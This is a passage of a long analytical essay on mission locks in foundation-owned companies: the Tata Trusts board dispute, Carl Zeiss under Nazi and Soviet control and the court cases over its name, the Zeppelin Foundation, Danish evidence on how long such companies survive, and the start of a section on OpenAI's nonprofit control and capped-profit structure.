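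The trusts have two nominees on the board, so if the nominees split, neither side has a majority. Lawyers for the trusts argue that without the nominees' approval, a proposal fails before anyone can use a casting vote. Tata Sons answers that this reading would turn a majority requirement into a unanimity requirement, and that its articles let the chairman break a tie among the nominees. The trusts reply that Tata Sons itself defended the nominees' veto before the Supreme Court when its ousted chairman Cyrus Mistry attacked it, as Business Standard's *Tata Trusts calls Chandrasekaran reappointment invalid, cites Mistry case* (2026) reports.

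The trusts' reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause, which gives the majority owner a say that the rest of the board cannot override. But the clause was not written for guardians who disagree with each other, and a company is also in a bad position if it cannot choose a chairman because two people have quarreled.

Both factions have also turned to the charity regulator. Srinivasan asked the Commissioner to investigate the Dorabji trust's appointment of trustees and its involvement in commercial affairs, according to Malik's *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026). Singh had earlier challenged a share transfer by one of the smaller trusts. The Commissioner's office dismissed his petition and said he had acted on his own, as The New Indian Express reports in *Tata Trusts gets clean-chit on share transfer row* (2026).

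In November the trusts sued in the Bombay High Court to overturn Chandrasekaran's appointment. On November 27 Justice Abhay Ahuja declined to postpone the next board meeting but made its decisions subject to the outcome of the case, which resumes on January 21, 2027. Three days later the board voted to send the Reserve Bank a plan for listing the company. Noel Tata dissented, and Chandrasekaran used the casting vote, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026). The board also rejected Noel Tata's alternative, saying it would limit the company's ability to finance its businesses.

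Some trustees and lawyers are studying whether suits in the dispute need the Charity Commissioner's consent. If so, the official who froze one of the two main trusts might also decide whether a case over their rights can proceed.

A listing could weaken the trusts' veto even if they win in court. Since 2023 India's securities regulator has required shareholders of a listed company to reapprove any investor's special rights every five years, with at least 75% of the votes cast. The trusts own 66% now and would own less after selling shares to the public, so they would probably need other investors' votes to keep their veto. As of early December 2026, the company's articles remain in force and the trusts still have their shares, but the board has acted against the wishes of the trusts' chairman on the year's two largest decisions.

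### What an enforcer needs

Guardians need at least the right to sue, and the Hershey alumni's case shows how much can be lost without it. A founder can avoid this problem by naming several people who may sue independently, including some with no connection to the trustees. The right is weaker if it requires a regulator's permission, particularly when the breach is a sale that could close before the six months are up.

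An enforcer also has to learn about a breach in time. In 2002 the trustees at Hershey had been working on a sale for months before the public learned of it from a newspaper, and the legislature responded by requiring notice. Notice is much less useful when a company gradually abandons its mission in practice, because no single decision reveals the breach. To detect that, the enforcer needs regular reports, access to the company's records and the right to question its managers.

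Public enforcers are short of money for lawsuits. Lott and colleagues, in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), counted about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across the American states that answered their survey, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee. A private enforcer needs a budget that the trustees cannot cut. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement, for instance, required Unilever to pay the legal fees of those enforcing it.

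Independence is the hardest of these to provide, because it depends on who is applying the pressure. Attorneys general do not need anything from a company's investors, so they are useful when investors want to break a lock, which is one reason their role matters at OpenAI. But they do need voters, so Fisher was badly placed to judge a sale that voters hated. If the government wants the lock broken, a public enforcer may be working for it. A private enforcer could resist, provided the trustees did not pick a friend. Founders who fear both investors and governments need both a public and a private enforcer, each able to sue without the other's consent.

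## When a government seizes the company: Carl Zeiss and the Zeppelin Foundation

A founder who trusts the state more than heirs or investors can make a government official responsible for guarding the mission lock. Ernst Abbe did this at the German optics company Carl Zeiss. Over the next 60 years, the officials who held the post served a grand duke, an elected republic, the Nazis and a Soviet military administration.

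### Abbe's design

Carl Zeiss opened a workshop for precision instruments in Jena in 1846. Abbe, who taught mathematics and physics at the town's university, worked out the theory behind the company's microscopes and became a partner in 1875. In 1884 the two men founded a glassworks with the chemist Otto Schott and Zeiss's son Roderich. According to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's timeline, Abbe wanted to give his shares to the university, but the law did not allow it, so he created the foundation instead.

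Abbe set up the foundation in May 1889 with a deed of only 17 paragraphs. In 1891 he transferred his own and Roderich Zeiss's shares to it, which made it the sole owner of the optical works. It became the sole owner of the glassworks in 1919, when Schott gave it his shares.

A full statute for Abbe's foundation took effect in October 1896. The foundation ran the optical works itself, and its statute was also the works' constitution. The bodies that control Bosch, by contrast, hold shares in a separate company. Abbe's foundation had no shares for an investor to buy, and the statute barred it from selling the business.

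In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Veb Carl Zeiss Jena* (1970), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, studied this statute to decide who owned the Zeiss name. The opinion describes a private foundation that ran its business for profit. The foundation spent the profits first on developing the business and on benefits for its workers, and only the surplus went to science and the working people of Jena. Each works had a board of management with three or four members, all of whom needed a lifetime employment contract. Before a member's fixed term ran out, the foundation could remove him against his will only for gross neglect or disreputable behavior.

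According to Pfeiffer's *Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung*, workers in 1896 received a minimum income, paid holidays, sick pay, profit sharing, a pension and a nine-hour day. Hiring and promotion were to depend on ability, regardless of origin, religion or politics. These were legal claims, so they did not depend on managers' goodwill. When Zeiss had to shrink after the First World War, it paid dismissed workers the compensation the statute required. In 1943 an employee's claim against the foundation still reached Germany's highest labor court. The locks at Bosch and Patagonia give workers no such claims.

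Abbe made the ministry in charge of education and culture the foundation's "special board," or supervisor. The ministry appointed a deputy, also called the commissioner, to represent it on the boards of management. Unlike a private owner, a ministry could not be bought or pass its role to heirs. Abbe also made some clauses permanent, including the one that fixed the foundation's seat in Jena. The works had to stay in the town's immediate neighborhood. Abbe evidently did not expect trouble from the state, but the Grand Duchy of Saxe-Weimar-Eisenach collapsed 22 years after approving the statute.

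### The Nazi commissioner

The Nazis could appoint the commissioner who oversaw Zeiss, so they did not have to seize the company. In 1933 they gave the post to Julius Dietz, a committed party member. The authorities rewrote parts of the statute without regard to Abbe's intentions and deleted the clause requiring tolerance of employees' descent, religion and political party. The regime also forced out Rudolf Straubel, who had helped run Zeiss since Abbe's retirement.

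The managers and workers resisted, and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, supported them. The dispute led to a lawsuit against Thuringia's interior minister over the changes to the statute. In 1934 Abraham Esau, a professor whom Pfeiffer calls loyal to the foundation, replaced Dietz as commissioner. But according to the Second Circuit, Esau and every member of both boards of management belonged to the Nazi party by the end of the war. Zeiss did not get the tolerance clause back until 1945.

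During the Second World War, Zeiss made range finders, rifle scopes and periscopes for the military. In the spring of 1945, it had roughly 15,000 workers in and around Jena, including 2,000 foreign workers and 3,000 conscripted laborers. As at Bosch, having no outside shareholders did not help either group.

By then the statute's text, the guardian and the company's conduct had all changed, although the foundation still owned its businesses. The change in conduct met the least legal resistance. Making periscopes was consistent with Abbe's aim of advancing the precision instruments industry, and Zeiss had already expanded to make rifle scopes in the First World War, under the original statute. The state deleted the tolerance clause, the part of the text that most directly contradicted the regime's policy.

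### Americans, then Soviets

American troops occupied Jena on April 13, 1945, but the Allies had assigned the region to the Soviet zone. In mid-June, shortly before leaving, the US Army forced both boards of management and about 122 scientists, engineers and managers to move to Heidenheim, in the American zone. The Zeiss board asked three trusted employees, including Hugo Schrade, to act for it in its absence. Most of the documents the Army took went to the United States, and Pfeiffer says the managers and scientists had to work from memory.

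Soviet forces took over on July 1. They kept Thuringia's new education minister in office, which made him the foundation's special board. He replaced Esau with his own appointee. On November 15, 1945, the foundation returned to the statute that had applied before 1933, which restored Abbe's lock on paper.

It stayed whole for about a month before the company itself was in danger. In December the Soviet military administration sequestered Zeiss, taking control of its assets but not yet ownership. It treated the assets as reparations because Zeiss had supplied the German military. From October 1946 it dismantled the plants in Jena and sent 94% of the equipment to the Soviet Union, along with more than 300 employees.

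The seizure of 1948 went further, because it took the ownership too. A commission in Thuringia listed Zeiss and Schott for expropriation, the Soviet administration approved this on April 17, and the state confirmed it by decree on June 1. The state paid nothing for the companies. That November, officials entered the Jena works in the commercial register as the property of the people.

None of these measures abolished the foundation. On June 16, 1948, the economic commission for the Soviet zone recognized its "existence and operation" and ordered a new version of the statute to suit state ownership. Nobody ever produced one, and the commissioner appointed for the interim never did any work. Abbe's statute therefore remained in force in Jena while a ministry ran the factories and no foundation body had any say in them.

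### Moving a seat that could not move

The managers in Heidenheim had at first let their stand-ins in Jena pose as the true boards, so that the Soviet authorities would not install communists, and had run the western branches under a power of attorney from Jena. After the expropriation this pretense had no purpose, so on July 30, 1948, they asked the government of Württemberg to give the foundation a seat in Heidenheim. A decree of February 23, 1949, granted the request and allowed three members of the Zeiss board to run the foundation's affairs. Another decree in 1954 removed Jena as a seat.

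Abbe had forbidden this. The legal argument relied on section 87 of the German Civil Code, which let "the appropriate authority" amend a foundation's purpose when the original one had become impossible. The lawyers in Heidenheim argued that Abbe's purpose of running an optics business could no longer be fulfilled in Jena, so the power to rescue that purpose also covered the clause about the seat. The western authorities formally broke with that clause so that the business could continue under the rest of the text.

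The camera maker Zeiss Ikon, two-thirds owned by the foundation, moved much more easily. It was an ordinary stock company based in Dresden, also in the Soviet zone, and its bylaws let shareholders meet in other cities, including Stuttgart. They met there on March 3, 1948, and voted to move the company. The foundation's managers, by contrast, were in litigation from 1954 to 1971 because of a clause Abbe had written to protect the foundation by keeping it in its home town.

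The emergency arrangement also weakened oversight. For ten years the boards of the two companies exercised the foundation's rights, so the managers supervised themselves. They gave up this role in July 1959, when the education ministry of Baden-Württemberg, the state that had absorbed Württemberg, became the foundation's administration and appointed a commissioner.

### What an expropriation means abroad

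Suppose the government of Larkwell's home country seizes the water filter company's factory and declares that it now owns the Larkwell name everywhere. Courts in other countries will often accept that the factory has a new owner, since it stands on that government's territory. They will usually reject the government's claim to a bank account in London or a trademark in the United States. A trademark exists separately in each country that protects it. The seized factory can go on making filters, but the old owner can stop it from selling them under the Larkwell name in America.

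This protection works only if the old owner still exists. In 1903 France dissolved the order of monks who made the liqueur Chartreuse and confiscated their monastery. The monks moved to Spain and kept making the liqueur, while a French liquidator ran the old distillery. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that the monks still owned the name in the United States and stopped the liquidator and his distributor from using it there.

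A foundation has no members or owners who could carry its identity across a border, as monks can, so anyone who controls its home town can appoint a new board and claim that theirs is the original foundation. In May 1951 an East German ministry ordered new governing bodies for the Zeiss foundation in Jena and mentioned the urgency of threatened lawsuits in the West. The appointments were made that June and backdated to June 1945.

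A second problem was that most Western countries did not recognize East Germany until the early 1970s. Courts let their own government decide whether a foreign regime counts as a state's government, and they traditionally ignored the laws of regimes it did not recognize. If courts ignored East German law, the foundation in Jena might not even be able to hire a lawyer abroad.

### Two foundations in court

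At first the two sides cooperated. The managers in Heidenheim offered Jena a license to sell under the Zeiss name in the West, and Jena largely kept to its terms until 1953. That year East Germany required Jena to export through a state trading agency. Shortly afterward the authorities arrested 15 Zeiss employees in Jena who favored working with the West, accusing them of sabotage and espionage. In February 1954 Heidenheim told its distributors abroad to stop selling Jena's products, and both sides went to court.

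East and West German courts each ruled for their own side. In 1957 West Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that the board members in Heidenheim had never resigned and that the business now had its economic center in the West. It barred Jena from using the Zeiss name in West Germany, although a lower court had wanted to bar it worldwide. East Germany's Supreme Court had declared in 1954 that the board had resigned and that the foundation still existed in Jena. When a Leipzig court later sent notice of a suit to Heidenheim, the managers returned it unopened and told the court that it had no lawful authority.

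In England, the Jena foundation sued the Heidenheim foundation and two British distributors on instructions from the council of Gera, the East German district that included Jena. The defendants argued that the council did not exist in English law because Britain did not recognize the government that had created it. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 1964. *Die Entscheidung des britischen Court of Appeal in Sachen Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung* (1965) analyzes that ruling. On May 18, 1966, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, reversed it in *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Rayner & Keeler Ltd. (No. 2)*. The judges reasoned that Britain recognized the Soviet Union as the power entitled to govern East Germany and that the East German authorities acted under it, so English courts could apply their laws.

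*Das Zeiss-Urteil des House of Lords* (Feige and Reichrath, 1966), published in an East German law journal, overstated the ruling by presenting it as a clear rejection of West Germany's claim to the name. In 1969 another English judge in the same litigation held that the earlier rulings had settled only whether the Jena foundation could sue, and that it was still open which body was Abbe's original foundation. Merrills, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, thought English law needed considerable development before it would balance the government's interests fairly against those of private litigants.

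Courts in Switzerland, Norway, India and Australia also accepted East German law, at least on whether the Jena foundation could sue. A Pakistani court held in *Carl Zeiss Heidenheim v Carl Zeiss Jena* that Württemberg's decree could not affect the company's organization in the Soviet zone, where West Germany had no authority.

The Heidenheim foundation sued in the United States in 1962. In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1968), Judge Walter Mansfield of the federal court in Manhattan began with the rule that a foreign government cannot expropriate an American trademark. The trademarks therefore belonged to Abbe's foundation, if it still existed, and he had to decide which of the two claimants was that foundation.

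Mansfield found this easy on the facts. The managers in Heidenheim had tried in good faith to carry on what was left of the business under Abbe's statute, whereas East Germany had set up the Jena foundation in 1951 as a "sham" for use in lawsuits. The English trial judge had believed Schrade, who denied that anyone had explained to him a letter in which the managers seemed to give up their offices. A diary discovered later convinced Mansfield that this denial was false.

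Whether Württemberg could move the seat was a harder question, because no German precedent settled it. Mansfield reasoned that the Civil Code of 1900 had put foundations under national law, which each German state administered. In his view, a state that had seized the foundation's assets could hardly be the "appropriate authority" to rescue the foundation's purpose, so another state where the foundation did business could act instead. He also pointed to Abbe's rule that the foundation should dissolve only if it could no longer run any business worth continuing, and inferred that Abbe would have preferred a foundation in Heidenheim to none.

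Mansfield also relied on the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not question what a recognized foreign government does on its own territory. The doctrine protected the decrees where they gave the foundation a legal home in the West, but not the attempt to end its seat in Jena, which was outside Württemberg's territory.

The Second Circuit upheld the decision in November 1970 but refused to award damages, because Jena's side had reason to believe in its own claim. Mansfield's reading of Abbe's wishes is persuasive, but he had to rely on expert testimony that the other side's experts contradicted to override a clause that Abbe had expressly made permanent. The US government had also announced in 1960, citing its foreign policy, that it regarded the western foundation as the legitimate one. In England, where the government had taken no such position on Zeiss, the courts never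 finally settled the question of identity.

The two sides settled in London in 1971. Heidenheim kept the exclusive right to the Zeiss name in West Germany, the United States and some other Western countries. Jena received it in the Soviet bloc and some other countries, and both could use it in a few, including Britain. Neither side gave up its claim to be the true foundation. Jena gave up little in the United States, where its main distributor had sold about $6.7 million worth of its goods between 1948 and 1966, compared with the $56.8 million worth the western firm had sold in the 13 years to September 1966.

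### Why the foundation survived in the West

Luck played a large part in this. If the US Army had left the managers in Jena, they would probably have had to work for the new owners or leave with nothing. The foundation also owned businesses and other assets worth more than 30 million marks outside the Soviet zone, so the managers had something to run. Their knowledge of how to design and make the instruments mattered more than the machines, which they could replace.

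Abbe's rules helped them prove who they were. Because a board member could lose his seat only in a few specified ways, a court could check whether he had lost it. The statute also gave the managers some authority to act when the special board was missing. But the rules helped only where courts would apply them, and they protected nothing in Jena, although they were in force there too.

The western foundation kept control away from the East German state and changed only the parts of the text that tied it to Jena. The company in the West made the same kinds of instruments as before, and Pfeiffer reports that the workers' rights took effect again after the postwar emergency. But for decades the foundation did little for science, the other half of its purpose. It says it resumed science funding in 2006, when the two companies first paid it dividends.

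### Reunification and the reform of 2004

In May 1990 the managers on both sides declared that they wanted a single foundation. In 1991 the states of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, the companies, and the agency privatizing East Germany's state firms agreed on the terms. The western companies took over the core optics and glass businesses in Jena. The foundation regained a seat there, and Jena's nonindustrial assets went to a new Ernst Abbe Foundation.

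The businesses were still not separate companies, so each was liable for the other's debts. This had become dangerous as they grew, because a crisis in glass could have ruined the optics business. From 2000 the foundation's leaders discussed a thorough reform with employee representatives, but the two sides disagreed about how much of Abbe's statute the foundation could and should change, and the dispute went to court. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart confirmed that the foundation could adapt the statute to new conditions within the limits the statute itself set.

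On July 1, 2004, Carl Zeiss and Schott became separate stock companies, each wholly owned by the foundation. The foundation says it kept the important employee rights and extended them to workers in the companies' German subsidiaries. The reform ended the shared liability, but it also created shares that somebody could sell, which Abbe's design had lacked.

The new statutes therefore bar the foundation from selling its companies or letting outsiders buy in unless a company's survival is at stake. Even then, all five people on the foundation's two decision-making bodies must agree, according to the text published by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2021). In a partial sale, the money goes first to the company in trouble.

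This bar does not cover subsidiaries, which the companies may sell. Outside investors own shares in the medical technology firm Carl Zeiss Meditec, for example, and in Schott's pharmaceutical packaging business, which went public in 2023. The bar is also not among the clauses that nobody may alter, which cover the foundation's purposes, name, assets, seats, governing bodies and amendment rules. But the purposes include continuing to run the two companies, so simply repealing the bar would probably contradict a permanent clause.

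A provision can be amended only in response to conditions that have made it impossible or unworkable, or that have put it in obvious conflict with the founder's intentions. The ministers for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia decide together, and the state supervisor must approve. They must then announce the change, with reasons, to every employee of the two companies and their German plants, and to Abbe's descendants living in Germany down to the third generation. Any of these people has 12 months to ask a civil court to set the change aside.

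Few locks have so many enforcers who are independent of the guardians, and the notice requirement ensures that they learn of the change. But the right applies only to changes in the text. If the companies gradually stopped investing in research without changing the text, an employee could not use this procedure. A three-member council appointed by the ministers has to watch for that.

The statutes also keep payments to the foundation small. A company whose equity exceeds 40% of its assets pays out 5% to 14% of its profit. On a profit of €500 million, the foundation would receive €25 million to €70 million, and the rest would stay in the business.

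Politicians are still the foundation's guardians, so the weakness of 1933 remains in a milder form. Both ministers must now vote on every decision, so one state government could not rewrite the statutes alone. If the ministers cannot act, the council takes over their powers until they can. If they can act and want to break the lock, the only safeguard in the statutes is the right of employees and descendants to sue in the state's courts.

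### The Zeppelin Foundation

Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin created his foundation in Friedrichshafen, on Lake Constance, at the end of 1908. A few months earlier one of his airships had burned near Stuttgart, and the German public had donated about six million marks so that he could build another. The foundation owned the airship company, whose gear-making subsidiary grew into ZF, now one of the world's largest suppliers of car parts. The count stipulated that if the foundation could no longer serve its purpose of promoting airships, its assets would go to the town of Friedrichshafen, which had to manage them separately and use the income for charity.

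By the end of the Second World War no German company was building airships, and the Allies had banned German aviation. In March 1947 the authorities in the French occupation zone dissolved the Zeppelin Foundation and gave its assets, including control of ZF, to the town. They could cite the count's clause to justify this. East Germany had no such clause to justify taking Zeiss, and it left the Zeiss foundation in existence without its business.

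The town kept the Zeppelin Foundation's name for the fund, which is not a separate legal entity. Through it, Friedrichshafen holds about 94% of ZF and pays for local social, cultural and educational projects. Control passed from the founder's appointees to an elected council, and the money has been spent roughly as the clause required. ZF has remained independent of outside investors, but its managers have to get along with local politicians. Its chief executive, Stefan Sommer, left in December 2017 after clashing with the town's representatives over large acquisitions.

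Some of the count's descendants, led by his great-grandson Albrecht von Brandenstein-Zeppelin, want the original foundation restored. They argue that its purpose had not failed, because the occupying powers had only interrupted it, and that those powers had pushed the transfer through. The argument has some force, because a company in the same group has built airships in Friedrichshafen again since the 1990s. But in 1947 nobody could build them or say when that would change, and the town has relied on the transfer for almost 80 years.

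The state authorities refused to restore the old foundation, and in 2020 the administrative court in Sigmaringen dismissed the descendants' suit, reportedly because they lacked standing. The descendants continued to contest the transfer, but Friedrichshafen has kept both the fund and ZF. Under the Carl Zeiss Foundation's present statutes, a great-grandson of the founder could challenge a change if he lived in Germany and sued within 12 months.

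## How long foundation-owned companies last: the measured evidence

Famous old foundations such as the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which has owned its businesses for well over a century, are a poor guide to how often foundation ownership lasts, because few people remember the ones that failed. To estimate the odds, researchers need a country with many foundation-owned companies. Denmark is the best candidate, and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has done much of this research.

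Thomsen (2026) estimates in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* that only 400 to 500 of Denmark's roughly 1,400 registered foundations own companies, and that many of those hold little more than property. He also advises caution about the research on foundation ownership, because it amounts to less than 1% of the literature on other kinds of owner, such as families or the state.

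### The 2018 study

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies under foundation control with about 50,000 other limited companies, using accounts from 2003 to 2012. They left out financial firms and the smallest companies. Because the foundation-owned companies were still much bigger, with 817 employees on average against 38, the researchers repeated the comparisons among large companies only, and again with companies in which a family held at least 5%.

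The first test of long-term ownership was how much the largest owner's stake varied over the ten years. The standard deviation of that stake was 3.5 percentage points lower at foundation-owned companies, after adjusting for size, profit and industry. It was also lower than at family firms. Foundation-owned companies borrowed less too. Equity, meaning funding not owed to lenders or suppliers, covered 52% of their assets, compared with 42% elsewhere.

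The average foundation-owned company lost more managers each year, but only because it had more managers. After adjusting for this, turnover was lower. The difference vanished after a year of losses, and managers then left foundation-owned companies more often than family firms. The authors suggest that owners who manage their own company find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. The turnover after losses is weak evidence against the worry that foundation directors grow too fond of the managers they supervise.

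The evidence on investment is weaker. An index from 0 to 1 combines nine accounting items on investment, staff and finance, and foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 against 0.46 for the rest. On the investment items alone, they scored slightly above companies in general and about the same as family firms. Among large companies, they scored lower than the rest. The index records only whether a company reports any research spending, so it may miss a real difference. Thomsen's review attributes more than 30% of Danish business research and about 12% of the economy's value added to foundation-owned companies, but a few drug makers such as Novo Nordisk probably account for much of that.

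About 1.5% of the foundation-owned companies and 2.8% of the others closed or disappeared in a merger. The study presents these as rates for the whole period, but it recorded closures year by year, and the figures make sense only as yearly rates. The difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms alone was too uncertain to rule out chance, so the study cannot show that a foundation keeps a company alive better than a committed family does.

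### Where the 60% figure comes from

Supporters of foundation ownership often repeat that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Both numbers appear in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), an unfinished draft. It has letters in place of some sample sizes and is marked on its first page as not for quotation without permission. The draft is dated November 2018, months after the journal accepted the finished article, but it cites nothing later than 2014, so the text is probably older.

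In the published article, 30% of foundation-owned companies last beyond 40 years, half the figure in the draft. The figure for other companies is still 10%. The authors do not explain the change. The peer-reviewed version therefore does not support the claim in its usual form, though the draft's numbers still seem to be in use. In a working paper version of *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, Schröder and Thomsen cite the 2018 article for the statement that foundation-owned companies live about three times as long as others. That ratio matches the draft, which gives average lives of 69.6 and 22.5 years.

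The published 30% survival rate is hard to reconcile with another result from Thomsen and colleagues, that 30% of the foundation-owned companies alive at age 30 were gone by age 60. For both figures to be right, at least 57% of foundation-owned companies must have disappeared before age 30, a yearly rate of loss more than twice that of the next 30 years. That is odd because founders usually hand over a company only when it is about 30 years old. The draft's 60% fits the other results better, so the published figure may be a mistake, but only the study's data could settle that.

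If the same share of the remaining companies disappears every year, a group with 60% left after 40 years loses about 1.3% a year, since (1 − 0.013)^40 ≈ 0.60. A group with 10% left loses about 5.6% a year.

| Figures | Yearly loss, foundation-owned | Yearly loss, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft: 60% and 10% last beyond 40 years | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Article: 30% and 10% last beyond 40 years | 3.0% | 5.6% |
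| Article: 30% and 80% of those alive at 30 are gone by 60 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Article: closures and mergers, 2003–2012 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Foundation-owned companies do better in every row, but their advantage ranges from a little under twofold to more than fourfold.

### Companies that had already survived

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise even if foundation ownership has no effect on survival. In this example, 1,000 companies are founded in the same year and disappear at 5.6% a year, whoever owns them. After 30 years about 178 are left, and the founders of 20 of them give their shares to foundations. Ten years later, 11 of those 20 are left. Looking back, 55% of the foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, compared with 9% of the others. This is close to the famous result, but the gap arises only because the donated companies had to survive for 30 years before their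 founders gave them away.

Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that their survival curves omit companies that failed before a foundation could take them over. They respond by comparing survival between ages 30 and 60, where the gap remains. This is a much better test, but as Børsting and colleagues point out in the draft, some foundations take over after a company turns 30, even in the second generation of a family. They propose measuring survival from the day the foundation was set up and comparing each company with others of the same age, which the published article does not do.

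The dates of the data cause a similar problem. A company that opened in 1950 and closed in 1980 is missing from records that begin in the early 2000s, so the old companies in those records are the ones that lasted. The paper explains how it treats companies still operating at the end of the period, but it mentions no correction for those that closed before the period began.

Founders also choose which companies to donate, and someone whose business is failing has little reason to set up a foundation for it. Thomsen and colleagues consider it "very likely" that such selection affects their results. Taxes may weaken this effect a little, because an owner who sets up a foundation to avoid tax need not have an exceptional company. According to Thomsen's review, high Danish taxes on private wealth used to push owners toward foundations, and far fewer choose one now that those taxes are lower.

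The authors count a merger as a death, so a healthy company that a rival buys at a good price is recorded the same way as a bankrupt one. The difference matters for judging a mission lock, because a lock is often meant to prevent a sale, while a bankruptcy may have nothing to do with the lock.

Denmark is an unusually safe place for a foundation, since a state agency supervises it closely and no government tried to abolish the model during those ten years. Børsting and colleagues note that foundation ownership was not uncommon in the United States until Congress changed the law in 1969, and that the Ford Foundation was originally meant to work this way. A study that followed company-owning American foundations from 1960 would probably show many of them losing their companies within a few decades, but a study of those that own companies today would miss nearly all of these losses.

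### Profits and sustainability scores

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. It matched companies whose largest owner was a foundation with at least 20% of the votes to family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Their ratio of market value to book value was also higher by about 0.5, compared with a sample average of about 1.5. These results count against economists' long-held suspicion that foundations make poor owners because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well.

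This is decent evidence that foundation ownership does not ruin a business, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. In slides on an earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen found that the profit gap shrank to 0.7 points when they adjusted for country as well as industry, a difference that could have been due to chance. They concluded that performance was "broadly similar." The main comparison in the 2025 paper adjusts for a country's legal tradition and economic growth, but not for all the other differences between countries such as Denmark and India. Foundation-owned companies may also grow more slowly because they are cautious. Block and Fathollahi found that German, Austrian and Swiss companies with foundation owners had slower growth in sales, though not in employment.

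Schröder and Thomsen accept that founders rarely donate failing companies, but they do not think this explains their results. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder could foresee a company's profits that far ahead. Other research also finds that unusually high profits tend to return to normal within about five years, so an initial advantage should have faded, but they saw no sustained decline. The argument about fading profits is stronger, because the 44-year average comes only from stakes that the foundations still controlled. A foundation that sold its company after a bad decade, or lost it in a bankruptcy, would not be in the sample, so the remaining companies would look durable whatever their founders had foreseen.

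Schröder and Thomsen also compared sustainability scores, which rating firms give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. Thomsen reports in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation-owned companies lead by 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. According to the published study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), the lead is clearest on the environmental and social scores, and the companies kept up their efforts during the 2008 financial crisis. In the earlier working paper, they scored higher than matched family firms and no worse than investor-owned ones. Lan notes in *Enterprise Foundations and Sustainability* that the financial and sustainability studies presumably rest on the same companies. They are therefore less independent than two separate papers would suggest.

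The crisis result is the most useful for judging locks because it concerns conduct under pressure. The slides also contain some direct measures of conduct, including fewer workplace injuries, lower carbon intensity and more recycling. But a rating firm applies its own list of questions to every company in an industry and does not check whether a company is doing what its founder asked. Larkwell, the fictional water filter maker, could raise its score by cutting its emissions and publishing an excellent safety report in the same year that it doubled the price it charged rural clinics, which would break its lock in practice. Even a reliable eight-point lead would show only that foundation-owned companies behave somewhat better by general standards, not that they keep their particular promises.

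Survival has the same limitation, because a company can outlast its foundation or its mission. The gear maker ZF has outlived the original Zeppelin Foundation by almost 80 years, and Ben & Jerry's is selling more ice cream than last year while its founders say its mission is being destroyed. Both would count as survivors. Survival is a better measure for foundations whose purpose is to serve the company, since keeping the company alive fulfills a good part of that purpose. Børsting and colleagues mention a study of 119 Danish foundation charters, 68% of which told the foundation to act in the company's best interest.

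### Counting broken locks

None of these studies counts how many mission locks have been broken. Manelli and colleagues report at least 200 steward-owned businesses in Germany and at least 50 American companies owned by purpose trusts, but these figures include only companies that have the structure now. They base their case that a purpose will last on the legal design, and they do not say how many companies have given up the structure.

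The draft of the Danish study has one relevant test, which measured how often the largest owner's stake fell from above half to below half within a year. This was rare at all companies and rarer at foundation-owned ones, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared similar companies. They distrusted that comparison because Denmark has few good matches within each industry. In Sweden, Henrekson, Johansson and Stenkula (2020), in *The Rise and Decline of Industrial Foundations as Controlling Owners*, found that foundations' role in controlling listed companies was "rapidly declining" after tax reforms removed their advantages. Controlling owners increasingly held shares directly instead, a shift that can reduce a foundation's influence without anyone breaking its charter.

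A proper count would start with every lock created in a given period, including those that no longer exist. For each lock, researchers would record its terms, any attempt to change them, who made the attempt, and whether the lock's text, control of the company or the company's conduct changed. They would also need similar companies without locks for comparison. Much of this data could come from Denmark, where the business authority has to approve changes to foundation charters and should have a record of them.

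Finding cases where a company broke its mission in practice would take far more work. It would require comparing each stated purpose with years of the company's decisions, and many purposes are too vague for two readers to agree on whether the company followed them. Researchers could start with charters that contain a checkable promise, such as a share of profits for science or a ban on selling the company.

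## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company that needs investors

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once had a mission lock that included a promise outsiders could check. A nonprofit controlled the business completely, and investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in. That cap is now gone, and the nonprofit controls much less than it did.

### The original lock

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so the founders meant to pay for research with donations. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but by 2019 only about $130 million had arrived, far too little for the computing power they wanted.

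In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors and employees a share of its profits. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main investor and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. According to press reports that year, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

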